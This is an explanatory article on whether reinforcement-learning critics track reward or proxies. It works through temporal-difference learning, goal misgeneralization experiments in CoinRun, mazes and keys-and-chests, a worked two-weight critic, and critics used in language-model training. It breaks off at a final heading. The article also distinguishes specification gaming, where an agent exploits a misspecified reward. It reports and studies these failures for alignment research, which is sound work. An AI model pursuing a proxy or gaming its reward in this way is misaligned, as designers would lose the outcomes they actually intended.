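# Whether learned value estimators track reward or its proxies

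## Reward, value and critics in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, a rule turns what happens into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward over time. Many of these methods also train an estimate of how much reward the program will collect in the future. The training algorithm uses this estimate to adjust the program, and some systems also use it directly to choose actions, so it matters whether the estimate tracks reward itself or something that merely accompanied reward in training.

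In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version in which the coin pays 10, everything else pays 0, and the coin always lies at the right-hand end next to a wall. On every training level, a value estimate that rises as the character nears the wall will predict reward just as well as one that rises as the character nears the coin, because the wall and the coin are always together. The wall is a proxy for reward because it coincides with reward in training but can be separated from it elsewhere. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it.

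### The parts of a learner

At each step the learner is in some state (in CoinRun, roughly what is on the screen) and takes an action. The *reward function* is the rule that gives the learner a number after each step or each episode, an episode being one run from start to finish. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

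Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later adds 8.1 to the return.

A learner discovers its return only after the fact. The *value function* is what it should expect beforehand:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

V(s) is the average return from state s if the learner goes on acting as it does now. The *actor*, also called the policy, chooses actions, and the *critic* is the learned part that estimates the value function. Liu's course notes, *Actor-Critic Methods*, describe the critic as estimating the average return to expect after an action, where simpler methods use the return that followed it on one occasion. Textbooks and papers often write V for both the true value function and the critic's estimate of it. The environment, reward function and policy together determine the true function, whereas the critic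 is trained and its estimate may be wrong.

Some learners also have a *world model*, which predicts what will happen but not how good it would be. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) gives an example in which a language agent in a text environment has a bowl of yellow and red paint and two candidate commands, one to mix the bowl and one to focus on orange paint. The world model correctly predicts that mixing will produce orange paint and that the environment will reject the other command. The critic, not the world model, then ranks the commands by giving a higher value to the situation in which the orange paint exists. The same environment prints a progress score in every observation. The critic reads this score although training never uses it as a reward, which makes it an obvious candidate for a proxy.

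The last term is the *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to supply the reward when nobody can write a rule for it. Chatbot developers use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often confuse the reward model with the critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers sometimes initialise the critic with the reward model's weights. But the reward model grades the finished answer, while the critic predicts that grade from a half-written one.

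### How value spreads backwards

A critic can learn before an episode is over, by comparing its estimate at one step with its estimate at the next. The gap is the *temporal-difference error*:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state exceeds the critic's estimate for sₜ, δ is positive, and the algorithm raises the estimate for sₜ by a fraction of δ set by the learning rate. Neuroscientists have also used δ to model the firing of dopamine neurons.

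In a simple example, a learner moves through states A, B and C in order and then exits. The only reward is 10, received on leaving C. With γ at 0.9, the true values are 10 for C, 9 for B and 8.1 for A. The critic's estimates all start at zero, and its learning rate is 0.5.

On the first pass, the estimates for A and B don't change, because neither state gives a reward and the next state's estimate is zero. The error at C is 10, so C moves to 5. On the second pass, the error at A is still zero. The error at B is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which moves B to 2.25. The error at C is 10 − 5 = 5, which moves C to 7.5. A does not begin to rise until the third pass.

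| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After pass 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| True value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The algorithm could instead wait until the end of the pass and move each estimate towards the return that followed. This would change all three estimates on the first pass, to 4.05, 4.5 and 5. Liu explains that actual returns are unbiased but noisy, while temporal-difference targets are steadier but carry over the critic's existing errors. Many systems combine the two methods.

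Under either rule, value spreads only along paths the learner has taken. Suppose B also has a side door to a room D, which holds a reward of 100, and the learner never opens it. No pass produces an error at D. If the critic is a simple table of numbers, D keeps its starting estimate of 0, and the estimate for B climbs towards 9 as though the door were not there. A neural network would probably not leave D at exactly 0, because it would estimate D's value from whatever D has in common with the rooms the learner has visited. The learner would not have checked that estimate against any reward.

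The actor also learns from these errors. On the second pass, the step from B to C gives no reward, but the error is +4.5, so the algorithm makes that step more likely in future. The critic's estimate for C has the same effect as a reward. This is very useful when the estimate is accurate, because the actor can learn that a step was good before it reaches the end of the corridor. An inaccurate estimate can train the actor to take the wrong steps.

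### Why value is not reward

B gives no reward but has a value of 9. A critic that estimated B's value at zero would be a bad one, because critics are meant to credit the means to later reward. A high estimate for something unrewarding is therefore not by itself a sign of error. In the CoinRun training levels, the ground beside the wall does have high value because the coin is there, and a high estimate for that ground becomes an error when the coin moves.

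Value also depends on the policy, unlike reward in this example. If the actor began leaving the corridor at B half the time, for no reward, the value of B would fall from 9 to 4.5 and that of A from 8.1 to 4.05, even though the reward function had not changed. A critic's old estimates can therefore become wrong when the policy changes, so it has to keep updating them.

Abram Demski and Steven Byrnes, who both write on AI alignment, once argued over what this means for safety. Byrnes had listed among the dangers of future AI systems that the value function might differ from the reward function. Demski objected that nobody wants them to be equal. What one wants is a value function that solves the equation which the reward function and the world jointly set up:

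V(s) = E[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s]

This is the Bellman equation for a given policy. It holds when the temporal-difference errors average to zero in every state. Demski illustrated the difference between reward and value with a playground slide. If the reward is for being high up, someone about to go down the slide is collecting a lot of reward but is in a low-value state, because they will soon be at the bottom.

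Byrnes replied that the difference between value and reward depends on what the critic scores. Suppose a planner imagines a long course of action and the critic rates all of it. If a person puts on their shoes while picturing the candy they will eat in ten minutes, the rating of that picture ought to agree with what the reward function will deliver when they eat it. After many trips to the shop, the shoes may acquire value even when the person isn't thinking of candy, and the critic is then scoring a state in the ordinary way. Demski thought the difference remained even for whole plans, because a reward function gives a number for each moment, while a value function gives one total that should include what comes after the imagined stretch, such as the slump after the candy. Demski also asked why anyone with access to the reward function would need a critic here, when they could add up the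 rewards. Byrnes answered that the learner has to predict those rewards, which may depend on something as hard to foresee as whether a person will be pleased.

Demski was right about the terminology, and Byrnes agreed that the comparison should be with the expected sum of rewards. But Byrnes's distinction still holds. A critic that rates complete imagined plans should come close to the reward function's own total for each plan, while a critic that rates single states should often look nothing like the reward function, as with 9 against 0 at B. Byrnes's later *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) considers only plans. The aim there is a learned value function whose estimate for a plan agrees with the reward the plan eventually brings.

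Demski also proposed a stricter test than average accuracy. The estimates should be reliably good and almost never catastrophically bad. A critic that tracks the wall in CoinRun would pass a test of average accuracy on the training levels but could not pass Demski's test.

### Which systems have a critic

The clearest cases come from games and robotics. The Dreamer system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) consists of three neural networks: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model predicts the next reward along with everything else about the future, and the critic judges how valuable each outcome is. The CoinRun agents also had a critic, since Langosco and colleagues trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can shift the actor.

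PPO uses its critic during training, and the actor can then run without it. Other systems also use value estimates while acting. AlphaGo used a value network to guide its search for a move during play. *DreamAvoid* (2026) does something similar for robots, using a world model to predict the outcome of each of eight candidate movements and a value model to score all eight in about 40 milliseconds. The score is a value only in a loose sense, because it estimates progress within a short window rather than the full return. Still, an error in such a model can immediately cause a bad movement, whereas an error in a PPO critic affects behaviour only through what the actor learns from it.

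When reinforcement learning is applied to a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or fragment of one), and the reward often comes only at the end. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that if this reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Early RLHF relied mainly on PPO, and therefore on a separate critic. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well without a critic, the open-source community largely gave critics up, citing memory, simplicity and the unreliability of the estimates.

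DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, making the tokens more likely if the answer was above average and less likely if it was below. It does not estimate the expected reward partway through an answer. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that direct preference optimization (DPO) also removes the separate reward model and the explicit reinforcement-learning phase. Models trained in these ways have no critic to examine, so any estimate of future reward they carry would have to be inside the actor.

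Critics have since come back into use for long tasks, where sampling a whole group of attempts is slow and takes a lot of compute. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one attempt per prompt and a separate value model, which is updated twice for every actor update. The method reached 29.8% on a benchmark of real software repairs, against 27.0% for an improved GRPO, and is part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one attempt per prompt but has no critic, and instead compares each attempt's reward with the average for the whole training batch.

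Wei and colleagues did more than 1,200 training runs to find out when a critic is worth using. PPO, which has a critic, generally did better than GRPO, which does not, when each update drew on few attempts. GRPO tended to catch up as the number of attempts grew, though it needed more of them on longer and more complex tasks. With agents that work in a computer terminal, PPO at 128 attempts per update matched GRPO at 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computing time. The choice therefore depends largely on compute, and critics may be the better choice more often as tasks get longer and each attempt takes more compute. The shift that Wei and colleagues describe is in open-source work, so it is harder to say how closed laboratories choose.

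## What it means to track reward rather than a proxy

People who say that a critic tracks reward may mean any of three things. *Accuracy in training* means that the critic's estimates of the return are accurate in situations like those in training. *Accuracy under separation* means that the estimates stay accurate when someone separates reward from the things that usually go with it, for instance by moving the coin away from the wall. *Representing the source of reward* means that the system contains some representation of what produces the reward, such as "touching the coin gives a reward of 10", and works out its estimates from that.

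A critic can be accurate in training but wrong when the proxy and reward are separated, as a CoinRun critic that tracks the wall shows. Even a critic that stays accurate when they are separated may not represent the source of reward. Suppose the critic is a table with four entries: 10 for a coin beside a wall, 10 for a coin alone, 0 for a wall alone and 0 for neither. Every entry is correct, but the table contains nothing about why coins give reward. If the game displayed a notice that coins were now worth 0 and gems were worth 10, the table would still value coins at 10 until the learner had collected several without reward. A system that represented the rule and could read the notice might revise its estimate at once.

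*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent, PlaNet, that comes closer to this. PlaNet has a learned model of what follows each action and a learned predictor of the reward in each state. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and adds up the predicted rewards. But the reward predictor could also have learned to predict reward from walls. Ngo and colleagues say that PlaNet plans towards internally represented goals if its reward predictor has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, but that it is unclear which representations it learned.

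A critic's accuracy when reward is separated from its correlates is also a matter of degree. The critic might handle coins without walls but fail on a coin that isn't yellow. Testers can only separate reward from the correlates they have thought of.

### A critic with two weights

The gap between accuracy in training and accuracy under separation already appears in a critic small enough to work by hand. Let its estimate be

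V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 if there is a coin on the screen and x₂ is 2 if there is a wall, because a wall takes up more of the picture. Each is 0 otherwise. Every training case has both, and the return is always 10. The error is then e = 10 − (w₁ + 2w₂), and gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the size of its feature:

Δw₁ = ηe, Δw₂ = 2ηe

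Here η is the learning rate. The wall's weight moves twice as far as the coin's at each step, so if both start at zero, w₂ equals 2w₁ throughout training. Learning stops when w₁ + 2w₂ = 10, which means 5w₁ = 10, so the weights end at 2 and 4. With η at 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (1, 2), (1.5, 3) and (1.75, 3.5), and the error halves at each step.

| | Coin and wall | Coin alone | Wall alone |
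|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Weights 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Weights 0 and 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Weights 2 and 4 (learned) | 10 | 2 | 8 |

All three critics in the table fit the training data exactly, as does any other pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 10. According to a theorem given in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), when a linear model has more weights than distinct cases, gradient descent from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This explains why training produced the learned pair, whose sum is 20, rather than (10, 0), whose sum is 100, or (0, 5), whose sum is 25.

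The critic's scores also depend on its starting weights and the sizes of its features, neither of which has anything to do with what earns reward. *Deep learning* (2021) points out that gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to the starting weights. A critic that began at (8, 0), perhaps because of earlier training, would end at (8.4, 0.8) and would score a lone coin at 8.4. With the original starting weights, but with a coin feature of 2 and a wall feature of 1, the critic would score a lone coin at 8 and a lone wall at 2.

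Temporal-difference learning would not help here. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Bordelon, Masset and colleagues, 2023) analyses linear critics in which each update adds some multiple of the features of the states visited. If every rewarded state has features (1, 2), the temporal-difference error affects how far the weights move but not the ratio between them.

If the data also include cases with a coin but no wall, still worth 10, then w₁ must be 10, and the original cases require w₂ = 0. The only exact fit is now the correct one, but the critic may take a long time to reach it.

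Let p be the share of cases in which the coin is alone. If p is small, the plentiful coin-and-wall cases bring the weights close to (2, 4) within a few updates. The error on a lone coin, c = 10 − w₁, is then 8. On average, each update pushes w₁ up by ηpc. This makes the estimate for coin and wall together slightly too high, and the common cases correct it by lowering both weights, w₂ twice as much as w₁. To bring w₁ + 2w₂ back to 10, they have to take back a fifth of the gain in w₁. What remains is

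c → (1 − 0.8ηp)c

The total for coin and wall settles quickly, while the division between them changes at a speed proportional to p. With η at 0.1, exact calculation gives these times for a lone coin to reach a score of 6, which is about half of the way from 2 to 10:

| Share of coin-alone cases | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 |
| 10% | 86 |
| 1% | about 870 |
| 0.1% | about 8,700 |

The product of the two columns is between 8 and 9 in every row, so the delay comes mostly from waiting for the informative cases. During that wait, the training error looks excellent. With 1% coin-alone cases, the average squared error at (2, 4) is 0.64, down from 100 at the start.

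Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a general form of this result for very wide networks trained on squared error. The error splits into independent directions, and each shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is larger for directions that account for more of the data. They also found that if cases within a group vary, which the example leaves out, even the best linear fit gives more weight to the larger group's features. For two groups with 90% and 10% of the cases, at right angles to each other, with average features of length 1 and a variance of 1, their formula gives the common group's feature a weight of 0.47 and the rare group's 0.09. Both would get 1 if there were no variation. Further training on the same mixture does not remove this difference.

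Classifiers can take even longer to stop relying on a misleading feature. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers trained with an exponential loss, whose reliance on such a feature can fade only as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the training time t. They also trained neural networks on data with 10 copies of each image that fit the misleading pattern and one of each image that broke it. The networks then relied more on the pattern, though the copies contained no new information.

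### The argument from underdetermination

The coin and the wall are one instance of an argument that applies to any learned function. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, state it in terms of two settings of a model's parameters that both do well in training but differ on new inputs. For a critic, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training corrects a critic's estimates only for situations that occur in training.
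2. Several functions fit those situations and disagree about others.
3. The learning process settles on the one that it reaches most easily, which need not be the one that follows reward.
4. A critic can therefore fit its training well and still misjudge situations in which reward and its correlates come apart.

The first premise is strictly true of a table, but a network's estimates for unvisited situations do change during training. Training never compares these estimates with rewards from those situations, as with the room behind the unopened door. In the two-weight example, every update that improved the estimate for coin and wall also raised the estimate for a wall alone, which was already too high.

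Developers can add training cases that separate reward from the proxy, and Langosco and colleagues found that even a few displaced coins helped a great deal. But such cases can be too rare to stop a learner from following the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for policies. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and following the proxy lowers the return on only a fraction α of training levels. A policy that always follows the proxy then loses at most α on average. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at that policy, as when α is 1% and ε is 2%. If following the proxy can lose more than 0.5 on 90% of deployment levels, the average loss in deployment can exceed 0.45. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish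 how likely it is. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose continually choosing training levels on which the current policy falls furthest short of the best one.

The second premise holds exactly when two features never separate in training, as the line of solutions w₁ + 2w₂ = 10 shows. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the same point about machine learning in general: far more predictors fit a finite sample than are optimal. Once training includes cases that separate the features, there may be only one exact fit, and the premise then holds only for approximate fits. Real training nearly always ends at an approximate fit, so the argument still applies to most practical cases. But it now depends on how long and how varied training is, and some people expect that with enough of both, a critic will eventually track reward.

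The argument depends most on the premise about ease of learning, which becomes circular if the only evidence that a feature was easy is that the network learned it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by setting the ease of each feature before training. They generated data with two features and separately controlled how reliably each predicted the label and how strongly it showed in the input. When the less reliable feature (right 85% of the time, against 90%) was 64 times stronger, nonlinear networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias was greater in deeper networks. With images, a standard network favoured the larger of two shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. If critics behave in the same way, they should be biased towards a wall over a coin.

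Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models were relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict the example of the two weights. The difference is probably that their features were only partly correlated, so the data determined the weight of each one. In the coin-and-wall example, the data leave the weights undetermined, so they depend on the size of the features.

The numbers 2 and 4 should not be carried over to deep critics. The result depends on the training algorithm, as *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes, and on how the model expresses its weights, which Zhao (2026) discusses as reparameterization in *From Approximation to Emergence*. For example, suppose each weight is the square of the number that training adjusts, which makes the critic a very simple two-layer network. Each weight then grows in proportion to its current size, and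 the wall's weight grows at twice the coin's rate. If both start at 0.01 and the steps are small, they end at about 0.22 and 4.89, so a lone coin scores 0.22 and a lone wall 9.78. For wide networks that learn their own features, *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) shows that gradient descent in general no longer ends at the smallest-weights solution. Training will still favor some fits over others, but in a deep critic it is much harder to predict which.

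The argument therefore shows only that a critic can end up tracking a proxy, since the thing that produces reward may itself be the easiest thing to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that in their simplest tasks, linear classifiers do not rely on the misleading feature once certain imbalances in the data are removed. To conclude that a critic probably will track a proxy, one needs a reason to think that proxies are usually easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may use simpler features than the real goal and may turn up more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. Both reasons are plausible for complicated goals but weaker when the source of reward is large, simple and frequent.

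### Similar failures with other causes

Specification gaming can look the same as goal misgeneralization. Suppose the designers want the agent to collect coins but write a rule that pays 10 for touching the wall. An agent that runs past a displaced coin to the wall earns the 10, and a critic that values the wall is accurate, because the mistake is in the reward function. In goal misgeneralization, the reward function is right, and the agent that runs past the coin earns nothing. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that behaviour that exploits a misspecified reward scores well on it, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly. Checking the reward the agent received will usually tell the two apart, though *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both faults at once.

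*Reward Function Design*, by Byrnes, describes the contrast in actor-critic terms. A planner rates its plans with the learned value function, and the reward function is applied only after a plan has been carried out. For example, a person may avoid an addictive drug because their value function scores taking it as bad, even though their reward function would score it as good. Most people would call that a good outcome for the person, but a programmer who had written the reward function would find the agent avoiding what it was built to seek. Byrnes also warns that a value function that fits the reward too closely will fit its errors and loopholes, so making a critic track reward better is an improvement only to the extent that the reward is right.

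Estimation noise is a separate problem. Suppose the return for coin and wall is 8 half of the time and 12 the other half. An average over 100 cases will typically be off by about 0.2, and over 10,000 cases by about 0.02. With more cases, the estimate for coin and wall together improves, but the estimate for a lone coin stays at about 2. Temporal-difference learning adds further noise because it learns from its own changing estimates. Bordelon and colleagues found that with a fixed learning rate this leaves an error roughly proportional to ηγ² divided by the number of episodes in each update. Lowering the learning rate over time removes that error, but it would not correct the estimate for the lone coin.

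Maier and colleagues divide a model's total error into three parts, which arise because the model cannot represent the right function, the data are a limited sample, or training stops short of the best fit. The two-weight critic could always represent the right function, since its weights could be (10, 0). When coins never appear alone, its error comes from the sample. When they appear alone in 1% of cases, most of the error after 100 updates comes from stopping early. Noise and missing situations both count as sampling error in this scheme, but they need different treatment, because more data of the same kind reduces only the error from noise.

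A proxy can also be confused with a means that deserves its high value, like state B in the corridor. Telling them apart requires breaking the connection with reward and seeing whether the estimate falls. Shah and colleagues ran a similar test in a grid world where an apple gives a reward of 1, a collision with a monster gives −1, and a shield gives no reward but destroys the next monster that hits the agent. Shields are useful only while there are monsters, which there almost always are in the first 25 steps, and agents trained on episodes of that length learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were mostly gone and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on the longer episodes.

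The training data contained enough information to avoid this, since the agents had sometimes been rewarded for eating apples and had never been rewarded for collecting a shield. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, did almost as well as those trained on episodes of 200. Shah and colleagues recorded what the agents collected but not what their training algorithm estimated, so the results are consistent with the agents overvaluing shields but don't show whether the fault lay in a critic or in the policy.

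## Experiments on what trained critics respond to

Unlike Shah and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues examined the critic directly. They trained CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then gave the trained critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view, and compared its estimates.

The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The rise towards the end was correct in training, because an agent that has nearly finished has already survived most of the hazards. It will also get the coin sooner, but this matters little. In one episode the agent reached the end wall in about 35 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.999 a reward that far away loses only about 3% of its value. The critic's mistake was to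 value the end of a level about equally whether or not a coin was there.

This critic was tracking a proxy, the end of the level. It could do this because the training data included no levels with the coin anywhere else. Noise might have made the critic's response to the coin less precise, but would not have produced such a strong response to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also measured how much each pixel affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Because the coin did stand out occasionally, they concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more. The comparison of images is stronger evidence because it directly tests how the coin's presence affects the estimate.

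### Why the actor and the critic disagreed

The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. All 114 times that it got there, the agent went through and kept moving right, so the actor had learned to go right rather than to seek what the critic valued most. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, and its estimate peaked just to the left of it, so an actor seeking the highest value would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

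Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, so the same training leads them to different solutions. The two share a convolutional network that processes the image, with separate layers on top. Their different tasks probably also contribute. "Go right" is nearly always a good answer on the training levels, so the actor can do well with very little information about where the level ends. The critic has to output different values at the start and at the end, and the wall is a conspicuous sign of the end. Neither was trained on the space beyond the wall, because the episode stopped at the coin.

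An actor could therefore learn a proxy even from a critic whose estimates were correct. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports treating the actor and critic separately. It proves a limit on how much worse an agent can do on the full range of levels than on its training levels, and the limit depends on how much information the actor's internal representation contains about which training level the agent is in. Experiments that record only behaviour, including the rest of the game experiments here, are thus weak evidence about critics.

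### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of training levels, agents became much less likely to run past it in testing, and larger shares helped more. This fits the explanation from missing data. They also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Even agents trained without any displaced coins hit it more often than that, so these agents may not have ignored the coin completely.

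In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different baseline. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. They attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they showed the agent jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. The two studies leave some doubt about whether the actor was attracted to coins at all, but any attraction was weak.

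Armstrong and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no rewards from the new levels. Their algorithm compared images from 50 test levels with the training data and produced two guesses about the reward, which amounted to "get the coin" and "get to the right". A person could pick the correct guess by looking at an example image for each. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, and an agent trained on the average of the two guesses got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary to some of the researchers' company, so it is hard for others to assess. But the two guesses show that the training rewards were compatible with both goals.

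Position was also a proxy in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese in varying positions also relied on the corner, until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the test offered a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). The training levels again lacked the relevant data, since they never separated colour from shape. Whether colour counts as a proxy depends on what the designer meant to reward, and if that was yellow things, the agent generalised correctly.

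The *Keys and Chests* task does have a right answer. The agent collects keys in a maze, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests gives a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a key was nearly always worth collecting. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and the detours delayed the reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Like the shields, keys were a means that had deserved a high value in training, and no training level had spare keys from which the agent could learn when to stop.

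### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

These failures all occurred when informative levels were absent or rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy based on *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. If reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and the cheese lies away from the usual corner in 1% of levels, a policy that always goes to the corner has an average regret of only 0.01. An adversary that chooses the levels can present only those with displaced cheese, which raises the average regret to 1.

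They proved that this works in the ideal case. A policy that can see the whole level could do as well as possible on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. With an ε of 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.02, whereas ordinary training could lose more than 0.45 in the earlier example.

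Real adversaries are imperfect. The simpler method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested keeps a stock of levels on which the policy seems to have high regret and trains on them again. A more advanced method also makes small edits to these levels. They compared both with training on a fixed mixture in three small grid worlds:

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the fixed mixture led to a policy that followed the proxy unless about 10% of levels separated the cheese from the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%.
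- In *Cheese on a Dish*, where the proxy is the dish, the fixed mixture succeeded from about 1%.
- In *Keys and Chests*, the fixed mixture again needed about 10%, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than the fixed mixture.

The last result came from a poor estimate of regret. A designer usually doesn't know the best possible return on a level, so the method uses the highest return any policy has achieved there during training. With few chests, a policy seldom gets a high return by luck, so the estimate is too low, the regret looks small, and the adversary picks the wrong levels. When the researchers supplied the exact best return, the editing method worked in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

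The method also needs separating levels, or edits that can create them, and a reward function that is correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured returns, not value estimates, so their results show that policies can be trained to stop pursuing a proxy but not what happened to the critics. There is no general threshold for the share of separating levels needed, since 2% made a large difference in CoinRun but two of the grid worlds needed 10%.

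### Critics for language models

Researchers can check a language model's critic more directly than a CoinRun critic. They can stop the model anywhere in an answer, have it finish from there many times, and count how many of the answers are correct. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this on competition problems with DeepSeekMath 7B, a model for mathematics, sampling 256 completions from each reasoning step. They counted the PPO critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the fraction of completions that were correct. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with the average result of nine new completions, and its accuracy was 70 to 90% throughout.

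The critic was much worse at comparing steps. For most of training, it picked the highest-value step from five sampled options little more often than chance (20%). Yet it appeared well trained by the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in true values that a critic's estimates account for. Its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9.

A critic can have high explained variance and still be unable to rank the steps within an answer. Suppose half of the problems have an average value of 0.3 and half have 0.7, and each step is 0.1 above or below its problem's average. A critic that responds only to problem difficulty outputs the problem's average at every step, so it can't rank two steps in the same answer. The variance of the true values is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and the critic fails to explain only 0.01 of it, so its explained variance is 0.8.

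Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their critic's errors grew later in an answer. They suggest that it had memorised the early steps, which resemble those in training, and could not generalise to the more varied later ones. That would be a problem of missing data, and they did not show that the critic was following difficulty or any other particular proxy. Its training targets are also very noisy, because a good step in a failed answer gets the same target of 0 as the mistake that ruined it. Better estimates helped the policy. VinePPO, which estimates values by sampling instead of using a critic, matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates with the 7B model and 9 times fewer with a 1.1B model. Sampling made each update slower, but the total time still fell by factors of 1.51 and 3.0.

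#### A critic that followed position

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of a proxy in its study of why PPO often fails on long chains of reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from a program that checked the final answer and was unlikely to depend on length, so the researchers looked at the critic.

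The critic had started with the weights of a reward model, which gave earlier tokens lower scores because the answer was less complete there. A critic should not do this, since an unfinished answer may be very likely to succeed. With these weights, its estimates rose as the answer went on, whether or not the reasoning was improving. Each rise produced a positive temporal-difference error, and these errors added up to make early tokens look better than they were, which pushed the model towards short answers. The critic tracked position in the text, a proxy that came from its starting weights, much as the starting weights affected the score of a lone coin in the linear example.

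Yuan and colleagues also found that the reward barely reached the early tokens. PPO usually combines actual returns with the critic's own later estimates, in proportions set by a parameter called λ. When λ is 0.95, a common value, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token further back, so only about 0.6% remains 100 tokens before the end. When λ is 1, the critic learns from the full return.

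Researchers first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy until its estimates settled, then used a λ of 1 for the critic and a lower λ for the actor. Together these changes raised the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes. The proxy was unusually easy to correct because the training data already contained answers that contradicted it.

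#### Critics that reason before they answer

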